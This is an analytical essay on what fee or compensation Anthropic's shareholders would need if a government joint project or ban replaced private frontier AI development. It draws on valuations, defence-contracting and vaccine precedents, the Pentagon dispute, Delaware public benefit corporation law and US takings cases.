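Many investors think Anthropic is worth less than its market value. A lower value would make a fee look better, since the company would be giving up less. Damodaran invited readers to submit estimates, and as a group they put the company closer to $1 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'*. Their most common complaint was that his 9.74% cost of capital was too low for such a risky business. He answered that critics should dispute his assumptions about the business rather than raise the rate until they got a lower value. Asianet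 Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports that he later cut his own estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because of higher computing costs and tighter regulation.

Two analysts at the research firm Hedgeye go further. One advised clients to bet against the shares and predicted a fall to $59, while the other valued them at $92. Morningstar, an investment research company, also valued them at $92, with scenarios ranging from $25 to $188. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) that optimism can temporarily raise AI valuations and leave useful investment behind after they fall. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can make these forecasts, since nobody knows what the industry will look like in five years.

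A fee would still fall short at the lower estimates of the company's value, though by less. At $59 a share, the company would be worth about $1.07 trillion, and investors would need $107 billion a year. At Morningstar's lowest figure, $25 a share, the company would be worth about $450 billion, and investors would need $45 billion a year, or 75% of the illustrative costs. At that price, a permanent 5% fee would be worth 7% to 13% of the company's value. The fee would fully compensate the owners only if the company were worth $60 billion or less, about $3.30 a share.

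In Damodaran's worst case the shares end up worthless, so an investor who thought this likely would welcome a government contract with any fee. But that investor has probably already sold to someone more optimistic, so the people who own the shares when a joint project arrives will tend to be those who expect the highest returns.

### Keeping the commercial business

So far the company has given up everything in exchange for the fee. A government could instead let it keep selling its existing models, and the fee would then have to replace only what the company gave up:

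value of fee ≥ value before the contract − value kept

A 5% fee on $60 billion, worth $30 billion to $60 billion, passes this test if the company keeps at least 96% to 98% of its $1.5 trillion value. A 15% fee passes if the company keeps at least 88% to 94%. Whether the company could keep that much depends on how much of its value comes from products it already sells.

A rough estimate assumes that sales stay at $81 billion a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Damodaran expects margins of close to 40% on frontier models and about 10% on cheaper mass-market models, which would mean profits of $32 billion or $8 billion a year. At a 10% cost of capital, the business would be worth between $81 billion and $324 billion. Shareholders would also keep the company's cash and short-term investments, which were $132 billion at the end of September and would be perhaps $240 billion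 after the offering. In total they would keep $320 billion to $560 billion and give up about $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion. To compensate them, the fee would have to be roughly $95 billion to $120 billion a year, still one and a half to two times the illustrative costs.

The low end of that range may be closer to the truth, because a frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a plan to use AI to build better AI and warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A ban that also stopped those rivals would protect Anthropic's current models for a while. But developers in other countries could catch up, and as they did, customers would have less reason to pay a premium.

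Anthropic's computing commitments could outweigh everything else in this estimate. The company made them to train and run much larger models. If it could no longer train those models, it would still owe more than $70 billion in the next 12 months, over 20 times a $3 billion fee. Damodaran counts the leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. A joint project would need a great deal of computing, so it could take over the contracts. This might be worth far more to Anthropic's shareholders than the fee. A company that owned less computing, or owed less for it, would gain less from having its contracts taken over.

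The project could also license the company to sell the new models, as Belfield's plan allows. If the licence terms were good enough, the company might keep nearly all its value and accept a very small fee. Investors' compensation would then come mainly from sales to customers rather than from the contract.

### Why a high return on capital doesn't help today's shareholders

Like a defence contractor, an AI company could earn a high return on the small amount of capital that a contract ties up. If its costs were $60 billion a year and it was paid within 30 days, the contract would tie up about $4.9 billion, and a $3 billion fee would be a 61% return on that capital before tax.

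A fee of $3 billion a year would be an excellent return for somebody who put $4.9 billion into a new company to do the work. For the existing shareholders, it would be a return of 0.2%, because the fully diluted company has about 18 billion shares at $83 each and the fee comes to 17 cents a share. The contractor would need little new capital, but that doesn't give the existing shareholders back what they paid for their shares.

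If the fee were the company's only income, its share price would fall until the fee offered a normal return. At a 10% cost of capital, that price would be about $1.70 a share. Anyone who bought after the fall would earn 10%, while the people who owned the shares when the market learned of the contract would bear the whole loss. These original owners could therefore lose nearly everything even if the company later earned a return on capital of 10%, or as much as 61%.

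The company could also return money it no longer needed. If it paid out all $240 billion of its cash and investments, shareholders would get about $13 a share, which they could invest elsewhere. But this money already belonged to them, and it makes up less than a sixth of the $83 share price. Investors paid the rest for future profits, which the company does not have and so cannot return.

Amazon and Google are in a better position than most investors. A joint project would have to rent or buy computing power, and they might recover part of their losses on Anthropic's shares by supplying it. A pension fund or an employee with stock options couldn't do this. A contract that suited the largest shareholders could therefore still be bad for the rest.

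### Testing for six more months on a fee

In the testing example, shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion have tens of billions of dollars at stake in the decision to test for six more months, while a contractor earning a 5% fee has much less at stake.

| Effect of six more months, in billions of invented dollars | Company selling its own models | Contractor on a $3 billion fee |
|---|---|---|
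| Cost of the delay | −20 (−50 with a rival) | 0 |
| Smaller chance of losing the business | +30 | +0.6 |
| **Owners' total** | **+10 (−20 with a rival)** | **+0.6** |
| Outsiders' gain from the smaller risk | +100 | +100 |

The delay costs the contractor nothing because the government keeps paying its costs and its yearly fee. An accident would end a contract worth $30 billion, so removing two percentage points of risk is worth $0.6 billion to the contractor. At the 5% rate, the contract is worth $60 billion and testing protects $1.2 billion. The contractor slightly prefers to test, but outsiders gain about 80 to 170 times as much from testing as it does.

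With so little at stake for the contractor, small details of the contract can change whether it prefers to keep testing or release the model. If the government treats the extra months of testing as an overrun, the contractor may go half a year without a new fee while its next job waits. That would cost it about $1.5 billion, more than the testing would save it, so it would rather release the model. A $2 billion bonus for finishing on time would also outweigh what the contractor gains by avoiding the accident, even though the accident would do $5 trillion of damage to outsiders.

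A company's leaders don't always follow its owners' financial interest. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that when trading opened, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He and the other founders have enough votes to resist shareholders who want a faster release. Under a plain fee, keeping this promise would no longer cost the company $20 billion or more. The promise would also be more necessary, because the owners would have so little to lose if the company broke it.

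A contractor that kept its commercial business would have more to lose from an accident. If its older models formed a business worth $200 billion that an accident would also destroy, six months of testing would protect another $4 billion. The delay would still cost it nothing while it sold only those models. Once it had a licence to sell the new model, each month of testing would again cost it a month of that model's sales.

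## Why do some companies work for governments at little or no profit?

A permanent 5% fee would be worth only 2% to 4% of Anthropic's valuation. But companies, including AI companies, have accepted much less than 5% for government work. Some had a much larger business to protect, some expected to profit later, some felt a duty or wanted the public's gratitude, and some had leaders who cared about more than profit. Several of these reasons would not apply to a company that had to stop selling frontier models.

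### The contract is small and the main business continues

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies at $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude, its family of models, to all three branches of government for the same price. Google then asked for 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI asked for 42 cents.

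These low prices are promotional. Federal employees who get used to a product may want to keep it when the price goes up, and a company that already serves government can mention this when selling to banks and hospitals. The company has to pay for the computing the agencies use, but it gives up little else, because it still sells the same models to everyone else at full price.

The Pentagon's agreements are larger but still small for these companies. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes for national security, each worth up to $200 million. It committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. The full $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's revenue for 2025. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, so $200 million was less than one day's sales.

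A company can take such a contract at almost any price because its commercial business continues whether or not it signs. A joint project that banned private frontier training would take away much of that business, so these deals are very weak evidence of the fee a company would accept from such a project.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Small contracts also give a government little leverage over a company, as the Pentagon found in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario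 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

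The designation cost Anthropic more than the contract. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government can also stop its contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars of business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has assessed that figure, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing over its losses.

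Two courts have disagreed about the designation, partly because Hegseth relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the part that rested on a defence procurement statute, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the part that rested on a 2018 supply chain law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges wrote that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the 2018 law doesn't require one.

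In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

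Up to $200 million was therefore not enough to make Anthropic drop two restrictions, and neither was the threat of losing much more. Investors didn't seem to mind much. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, although revenue was growing so fast that the valuation might have risen more without the dispute. It isn't clear that the Pentagon objected to the restrictions themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. The two companies' terms may differ in ways that matter to the military.

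Anthropic could afford to refuse because nearly all its revenue came from other customers. A contractor whose only customer was the joint project would lose almost all its revenue by refusing an order, even one it considered unsafe. The people who design a project might welcome a more obedient contractor, but they would also lose a check on their mistakes.

### Later profits pay for the early work

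Defence companies often accept thin profits, or even losses, while designing a weapon because they expect to make money building it. The economist William Rogerson set out the reasoning in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989). The Pentagon wants companies to come up with better aircraft and missiles, but it can't easily write a contract for a good idea nobody has had yet, or prove in court that an idea wasn't good enough. Instead, it can let the company with the best design earn more than its cost of capital on the production contracts that follow. These extra profits act as a prize, and companies compete for it by spending their own money and their best engineers' time on early work that pays badly.

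On this view, an official who removed all the extra profit from production contracts would save money on the current aircraft but get worse designs for the next one.

Rogerson tested the idea with share prices. If production contracts paid only a normal return, winning one wouldn't make a company more valuable, so its share price should hardly move. He measured how the stock market responded to the Pentagon's choice of contractor for 12 major aerospace systems, and concluded that the contracts did include prizes above a normal return.

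The movement in the winner's shares understates the prize, because investors have already counted on some chance of winning. If they gave the company a probability *p* of winning a prize worth *V*, its value already included *pV*, and the news adds only the rest:

rise in the winner's value = (1 − *p*) × *V*

If investors think a company has a 50% chance of winning a contract, and its value rises by $100 million when it wins, then winning is worth $200 million, because the share price already included half of that value. A company that was almost certain to win could gain a very valuable contract and see its share price barely move.

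A joint project could use the same method by paying a small fee for development and promising the contractor a licence to sell the finished model. A company worth $1.5 trillion that received a fee worth about $50 billion would still be short by $1.45 trillion. If later sales earned 5% of revenue above the cost of capital (an invented figure), the company would need $2.9 trillion of sales every year, for ever, to fill that gap at a 10% discount rate. Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic assumed revenue of only $1 trillion by 2036. A licence could fill the gap only if the company earned commercial margins on a product that customers badly wanted, and these are far higher than the margins on a fighter aircraft.

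The company would also have to trust the promise. Defence contractors have received production contracts for decades and can expect more, since the Pentagon will want new designs from them again. A joint project might happen only once. After the government had the finished model, it would have good reason to decide that the licence was too generous, or too dangerous, to honour. Investors would therefore discount the promise unless a contract or statute protected it.

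A prize can encourage haste as well as good design. If the licence expires on a fixed date, the winner loses six months of profit by testing for six more months. A licence that lasts for a fixed number of years after release would be safer, because the same delay would only postpone the profit.

Rogerson's argument also raises a problem for plans that pay nothing for what AI companies have already built. Investors funded today's models because they expected a prize. If a government takes over once the hard work is done and pays only a contractor's fee, it gets the models cheaply, but investors may be less willing to fund the next important technology.

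### Duty and reputation

AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine is probably the best-known recent case of a company giving up profit on an important product. The company developed it with the University of Oxford and promised to supply it at no profit during the pandemic. Governments paid roughly $2 to $5 a dose. Pfizer made no such promise and charged $19.50 a dose in its first American contract, which was for 100 million doses.

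| Company | Pricing in 2021 | COVID-19 vaccine revenue in 2021 | Share of the company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | At cost until late in the year | About $4 billion | About a tenth |
| Pfizer | Commercial | About $37 billion | Nearly half |
| Moderna | Commercial | About $18 billion | Nearly all |

AstraZeneca and its partners supplied about 2.5 billion doses that year. If they had charged $10 more per dose, they would have collected another $25 billion. AstraZeneca did give up money, but less than this, because many of the buyers were poor countries that couldn't have paid more, and its partners would have kept some of the extra revenue.

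AstraZeneca also gave up profit only temporarily. It had promised to do so for as long as the pandemic lasted. In November 2021 it said that it would take new orders at a modest profit, while continuing to supply low-income countries at cost, although the World Health Organization didn't declare the global emergency over until May 2023. A pledge to develop AI for a small fee would have no obvious end date, and shareholders who would accept low returns for two years might not accept them for twenty.

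AstraZeneca didn't get much gratitude either. The European Commission sued it in 2021 over late deliveries, and reports of rare blood clots led several countries to restrict its vaccine. An AI contractor would run a similar risk, since the public might well blame it for an accident even if the government had decided to release the model.

The table suggests that AstraZeneca's income from other products explains its pledge better than generosity alone does. The company sold cancer and heart drugs throughout the pandemic, and the vaccine was a small part of its business. Moderna had no other product on the market. If it had sold its vaccine at cost, it would have given up a profit of about $12 billion, and with it nearly all the return its investors had been waiting for. Like AstraZeneca, DuPont had other income, from its large chemicals business, when it built the Manhattan Project's plutonium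 works for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

Anthropic and OpenAI are like Moderna, because frontier models are most of what they have to sell. Google DeepMind is more like AstraZeneca, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. Alphabet would also benefit more from a good reputation than would a company with nothing left to sell to the public.

### Directors who may put other things before profit

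Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Their directors are therefore not strictly required to get the best price they can for shareholders. Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's prospectus gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

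*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, have discretion to refuse a high offer for the public's sake. By the same reasoning, they could accept a low one, such as a contract at 5% above cost, if they honestly believed that a joint project was the safest way to build AI.

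Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, even at a cost to near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its aims and isn't obliged to sacrifice profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A contract that wiped out most of a $1.5 trillion valuation would be such a test.

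Anthropic's board would normally decide whether to sign a contract, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. If the deal also needed shareholders' approval, as a sale of nearly all the company's assets would, the founders could decide the vote with their special share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the share's rules. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, it follows the split among ordinary shareholders. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. Until then, a few founders who agree with one another can accept terms that nearly every other shareholder would reject.

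The founders would lose a great deal themselves. Financial Express lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offering price of $83. At $1.70, the price that a fee alone might support, those shares would be worth about $2.9 billion, leaving aside the company's cash. Each founder would still be very rich. However, they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the causes they mean to support would bear most of the loss, about $110 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, worth around $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit. A founder who cared nothing for personal wealth could still believe that this money would do more good than a government project.

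The same people might also refuse on principle. Anthropic's leaders turned down the Pentagon's terms because they cared about something besides money, and a joint project would probably require broad rights to use its models for defence. Anthropic is also unwilling to slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. A ban that also covered its competitors would meet that condition, unlike a contract that left them free to carry on.

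OpenAI has made a more specific promise. Its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It doesn't specify a fee, so OpenAI could keep its promise by assisting for nothing or for a generous fee. OpenAI would also judge whether a project was safe enough and close enough to success. A new joint project that needed OpenAI's staff to make progress is unlikely to be ahead of OpenAI, so the promise probably wouldn't apply to it. The promise makes it easier for OpenAI's leaders to justify joining a project they already favour, but a government couldn't use it to hold them to a low fee.

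### Could other shareholders stop the deal?

Ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders. Public investors will have "zero voice" in how the company is run, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). They could sell their shares, but only at the price buyers would pay after hearing about the contract.

They could also sue. Delaware lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' balancing of interests if together they own 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which many investment funds would have. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of sound business judgment would approve.

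Directors who studied the company's value, took advice and recorded why they thought the project was safer would probably meet this standard. Their own shareholdings might even help them, since they would be losing money along with everybody else. Their position would be weaker if the project had promised them senior jobs or a private payment. It would be stronger if the government had already banned private frontier training, because they could then compare the fee with what little remained of the business. (What a government may owe investors after such a ban is a separate question.)

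Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors can't rely on a public purpose in the same way. Courts still give directors wide discretion over which contracts to accept, and Alphabet's directors could defend a small fee as good for the company's reputation or its relations with regulators. They would find it much harder to justify giving away a large part of the company's value for the good of humanity.

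### Would the staff stay?

A contract would bind the company but not its researchers, who are paid partly in shares. An engineer with $5 million of Anthropic shares at the offering price would have about $100,000 if the share price fell to $1.70.

The government wouldn't automatically make up the difference. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, it doesn't reimburse pay whose value depends on the company's share price. It also limits the yearly pay a contractor can bill for any one employee, to $671,000 in 2025. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, and a joint project would have to use those exceptions freely.

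The contractor couldn't easily cover the cost itself. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue over the past year at $6.6 million per employee, which implies a staff of roughly 5,000. Paying each of them an extra $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, more than a $3 billion fee. The project could keep the staff without giving the shareholders anything if it reimbursed this money as an allowed cost. A government might find it attractive to pay a small fee and very large salaries.

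People work at these companies for reasons besides money. Newmoney reports that Anthropic sees its mission as an advantage in attracting talented staff, and warns that drifting away from it could damage the company's culture. Some researchers would probably stay for a cash salary if they believed a joint project was the safest way to build AI. Others might leave over military uses, secrecy rules or the need for a security clearance. Foreign employees might not be eligible for clearance.

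A ban would make leaving less attractive to researchers, because no other company in the member countries could offer frontier work. Those who left anyway would go to universities, other industries or countries outside the agreement. The last group would be a particular concern for a project meant to prevent a dangerous race.

### When could a modest fee be enough?

A modest fee works best for a company that keeps most of its existing business. Alphabet could lend DeepMind's researchers to a joint project for a few percent above cost and still earn its advertising revenue. But unless the project licensed the newest models back to Alphabet, the fee would also have to cover what its search engine and cloud business lost by not being able to use them.

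Anthropic and OpenAI would need something more, such as a legally protected right to sell what they built, or a short contract after which they could return to their own business. If the contract lasted two years, paid a small fee and put rivals under the same restrictions, their investors would give up roughly as much as AstraZeneca's did. They would give up much more than any of the companies in this section did if private development were permanently banned.

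Without those protections, Anthropic's board and founders might still accept a low fee for the sake of safety, and Delaware law would probably allow it. The government would have to pay researchers enough to keep them, apply the same rules to competitors, and agree to limits on use that the founders found acceptable. It would then have a willing contractor. Pension funds, early investors and members of the public who bought shares in November would bear most of the loss without having had a say in the decision.

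## What would investors be owed if private frontier development were banned?

After a ban on private frontier training, a company that refused a contract would keep only the work that remained legal and any claim against the government for its losses. The more likely courts were to uphold that claim, the higher the fee the company could demand. With a weak claim, it might get no better offer than a fee that would have seemed far too low before the ban.

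In the United States, investors' claims would rest mainly on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the clause doesn't otherwise limit what the government can seize. The government nearly always has to pay when it takes over property, but usually doesn't when it only restricts what owners do with it. A joint project might involve both, so the compensation owed would depend on which steps the government took, and perhaps on their order.

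### A ban on large training runs

Courts judge most restrictions by a test from the Supreme Court's 1978 Penn Central decision. New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Court considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. A physical takeover is more likely to require compensation than a general rule made for the public's benefit. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

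Even if a ban cut an AI company's value by 80%, its investors could lose a claim for compensation, as owners with similar losses have. When Kansas banned alcohol, a brewery worth $10,000 was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose, and the Supreme Court held in 1887 that the state owed its owner nothing. In 1915 it ruled against a Los Angeles brickmaker who said that a local ban had cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000. These cases are old, but in 2001 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the federal government, observed that owners who won had generally lost well over 85% of their property's value.

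If a rule destroys all of a piece of land's economic value, however, the government must normally pay the owner under the Supreme Court's 1992 Lucas decision. In the same opinion, the Court warned that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. Models and chips aren't land, and a company that could still sell older models wouldn't have lost everything anyway.

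The argument about expectations could favor either side. The federal government encouraged private AI development and, in a June 2026 executive order, took credit for the investment that followed, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. But the companies have warned that their technology is dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In an interview for *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum said that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. A fund that invested in 2021 could more plausibly claim that a ban was a surprise than someone who bought shares in November 2026. However, the ban would affect the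 company's property, so a court would probably ask what the company had expected.

The closest precedent on the character of the action is Central Eureka Mining (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. The order lasted until mid-1945, and the mine owners sued. The Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Justice Harlan dissented, seeing no practical difference between closing the mines and temporarily taking them over.

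A government that banned private training because it wanted the researchers would be doing much the same thing. The AI companies could reply that the gold stayed in the ground until the war ended, while a frontier model loses much of its value within a year or two. They could also say that the Court gave the government more leeway because of the world war. Their case would be even weaker if the ban were a short pause, because in 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking.

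The government would therefore probably owe nothing for a ban alone. But no court has ruled on a ban like this, and the size of the loss might make judges reluctant to apply a precedent about gold mines.

Companies could also challenge the ban on grounds other than takings. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment could limit AI licensing and the classification of research. Winning on one of these grounds might help investors more than compensation would, because a takings claim normally ends in a payment, while a successful free speech claim could lead a court to strike down the ban and restore the company's outside option.

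### Taking over the business

The government's position is much weaker if it takes over the company's property and uses it. During the Second World War the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. The owner had no other plant and had to stop serving its customers for more than three years. The government was willing to pay rent for the building and machinery. In 1949 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the owner could also claim for lost customers, because they were part of the laundry's going-concern value (what a working business is worth beyond its physical assets).

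The government may owe compensation even if it leaves the managers in place. It took control of the country's coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that this was a taking. One mining company, Pewee Coal, received $2,241.26 for losses under government control. A joint project that took over an AI company's data centres and told its managers what to train would be much like the mine seizures.

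Seizing model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, would probably be a taking too. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the government must pay for raisins it takes from farmers just as it must for land, and in 1984 it recognised trade secrets as property. Elon Musk's company xAI already makes this argument about a much smaller intrusion, a California law that requires developers to publish "high-level" information about their training data, as Lawfare explains. According to LawAI, xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets by destroying their economic value.

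Weights are unusual because the government can copy them and leave the company the original. If the company could keep selling the model, it would lose some secrecy but not necessarily many sales. If the government also barred the company from using the original, the company could lose nearly all of the model's value.

Dolbow (2026) notes in *The Public Franchise Tradition as a Limit on Patent Takings* that the Supreme Court has left open whether the Takings Clause protects patents. An appeals court has held that when the government uses a patent without permission, the owner's only remedy is under a separate law, Section 1498, which usually produces a royalty. These patent rules matter less for AI companies, which protect their most valuable methods mainly by keeping them secret.

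The government can't seize the staff, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour outside military service and criminal punishment. A company doesn't own its researchers either, so if a ban led them to join the project, shareholders would have little claim. But if the government took over the whole business with its staff in place, the company could argue that a trained team was part of the going-concern value.

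| Government action | Closest precedent | Likely payment | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Gold mines | None | Size and permanence of the loss |
| Pause of a few months | Lake Tahoe | None | How long a pause can last |
| Copying weights while the company keeps selling | Trade secrets | Value of the lost secrecy | How to measure it |
| Taking weights and stopping their use | Raisins, trade secrets | Market value | Whether an earlier ban lowers it |
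| Running the company's data centres | Laundry, coal mine | Rent, perhaps going-concern value | Whether the company could have carried on elsewhere |
| Hiring researchers after a ban | Gold mines | None to shareholders | Whether the ban and the hiring count as one takeover |

### Does the government pay the price before or after the ban?

Just compensation generally excludes value created by the government's own demand. In 1949, the Supreme Court held that an owner whose tugboat the government had requisitioned couldn't claim the increase in its price caused by the wartime need for tugs. If AI shares rose because investors expected a joint project to buy them, the government wouldn't have to pay for that rise. Courts also base compensation on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. If the project used seized weights to build something worth $10 trillion, the original investors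 would have no right to a share of that value.

The law is less clear when the government has lowered a property's value before taking it. During the war, the Army requisitioned a large stock of black pepper. The owner wanted 22 cents a pound, but the Court awarded the legal maximum price of 6.63 cents, although the owner could have waited for price controls to end. By this reasoning, a government could ban private training, wait for a company's value to fall from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, and then take it at the lower price.

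The company would respond that when the government takes land for a road, appraisers normally ignore any fall in value caused by the road project. It would argue that the ban and the purchase were likewise parts of one plan. The government would say that the ban was an ordinary safety law that would have applied even if the government had bought nothing. In this example, $1.2 trillion depends on which side the court believes, so what officials write down about their reasons matters.

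### Taking only the votes

Porcaro points out that seizing a controlling stake in a company would be cheaper than seizing the whole company. In his example, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, so seizing all of them costs $200 million, while seizing a controlling 51% costs $102 million. Controlling Anthropic would take only the founders' special share and the stock held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, neither of which has any claim to the company's profits. Porcaro argues that control must be worth something, but that a court might value it far below the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation. He also thinks other shareholders could have a weak case for compensation, since Anthropic told them that its directors might put its public purpose first.

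This approach would work best if the government left the business largely unchanged. Under Delaware law, new directors would still have to weigh shareholders' financial interests. If they turned the company into a contractor working for a 5% fee, shareholders could argue that the government had taken the value of their shares as well as their voting rights. Porcaro calls the approach novel and expects lawsuits and resignations among engineers.

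Investors would have a clearer claim to compensation if the government took ordinary shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed making large AI companies give half their stock to the public. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, says that calling the transfer a tax wouldn't solve the problem, because stock is private property. Under current law, then, a government may have to compensate investors for taking half of a company's shares but not for a ban that makes all of them nearly worthless.

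### What the Defense Production Act allows

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a compulsory contract also takes priority over the company's other orders, but the company can still charge its normal price. Under the regulations, a supplier can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable commercial orders, but it can insist on its regular terms of sale. A company that normally sells access to a model at a 40% margin could therefore earn the same margin on a compulsory order. The Act doesn't authorise price controls unless Congress separately approves them.

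The power to compel orders is a poor fit for building a new model. A supplier can usually refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, and AI companies don't ordinarily sell the training of a secret model for one customer. If a court required the work anyway, there would be no regular price, so the two sides would probably negotiate a fee. The power also excludes employment contracts, so it wouldn't cover the researchers.

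Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Act to monopolise computing power, and AI companies would struggle to claim compensation for this. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a customer, Omnia, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. If chips that an AI company had ordered went to a joint project, the company would be in Omnia's position, although the chip maker would still be paid.

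The 1950 law also let the President requisition property in return for payment, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who seized an AI company without approval from Congress would risk losing in court, as Truman did after he seized the steel mills in 1952. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard expects such limits to matter little, because a determined government can rewrite the law. Congress could give the President more power to seize companies, but an ordinary law couldn't remove the government's constitutional duty to pay for what it takes.

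### What inventors received for atomic patents

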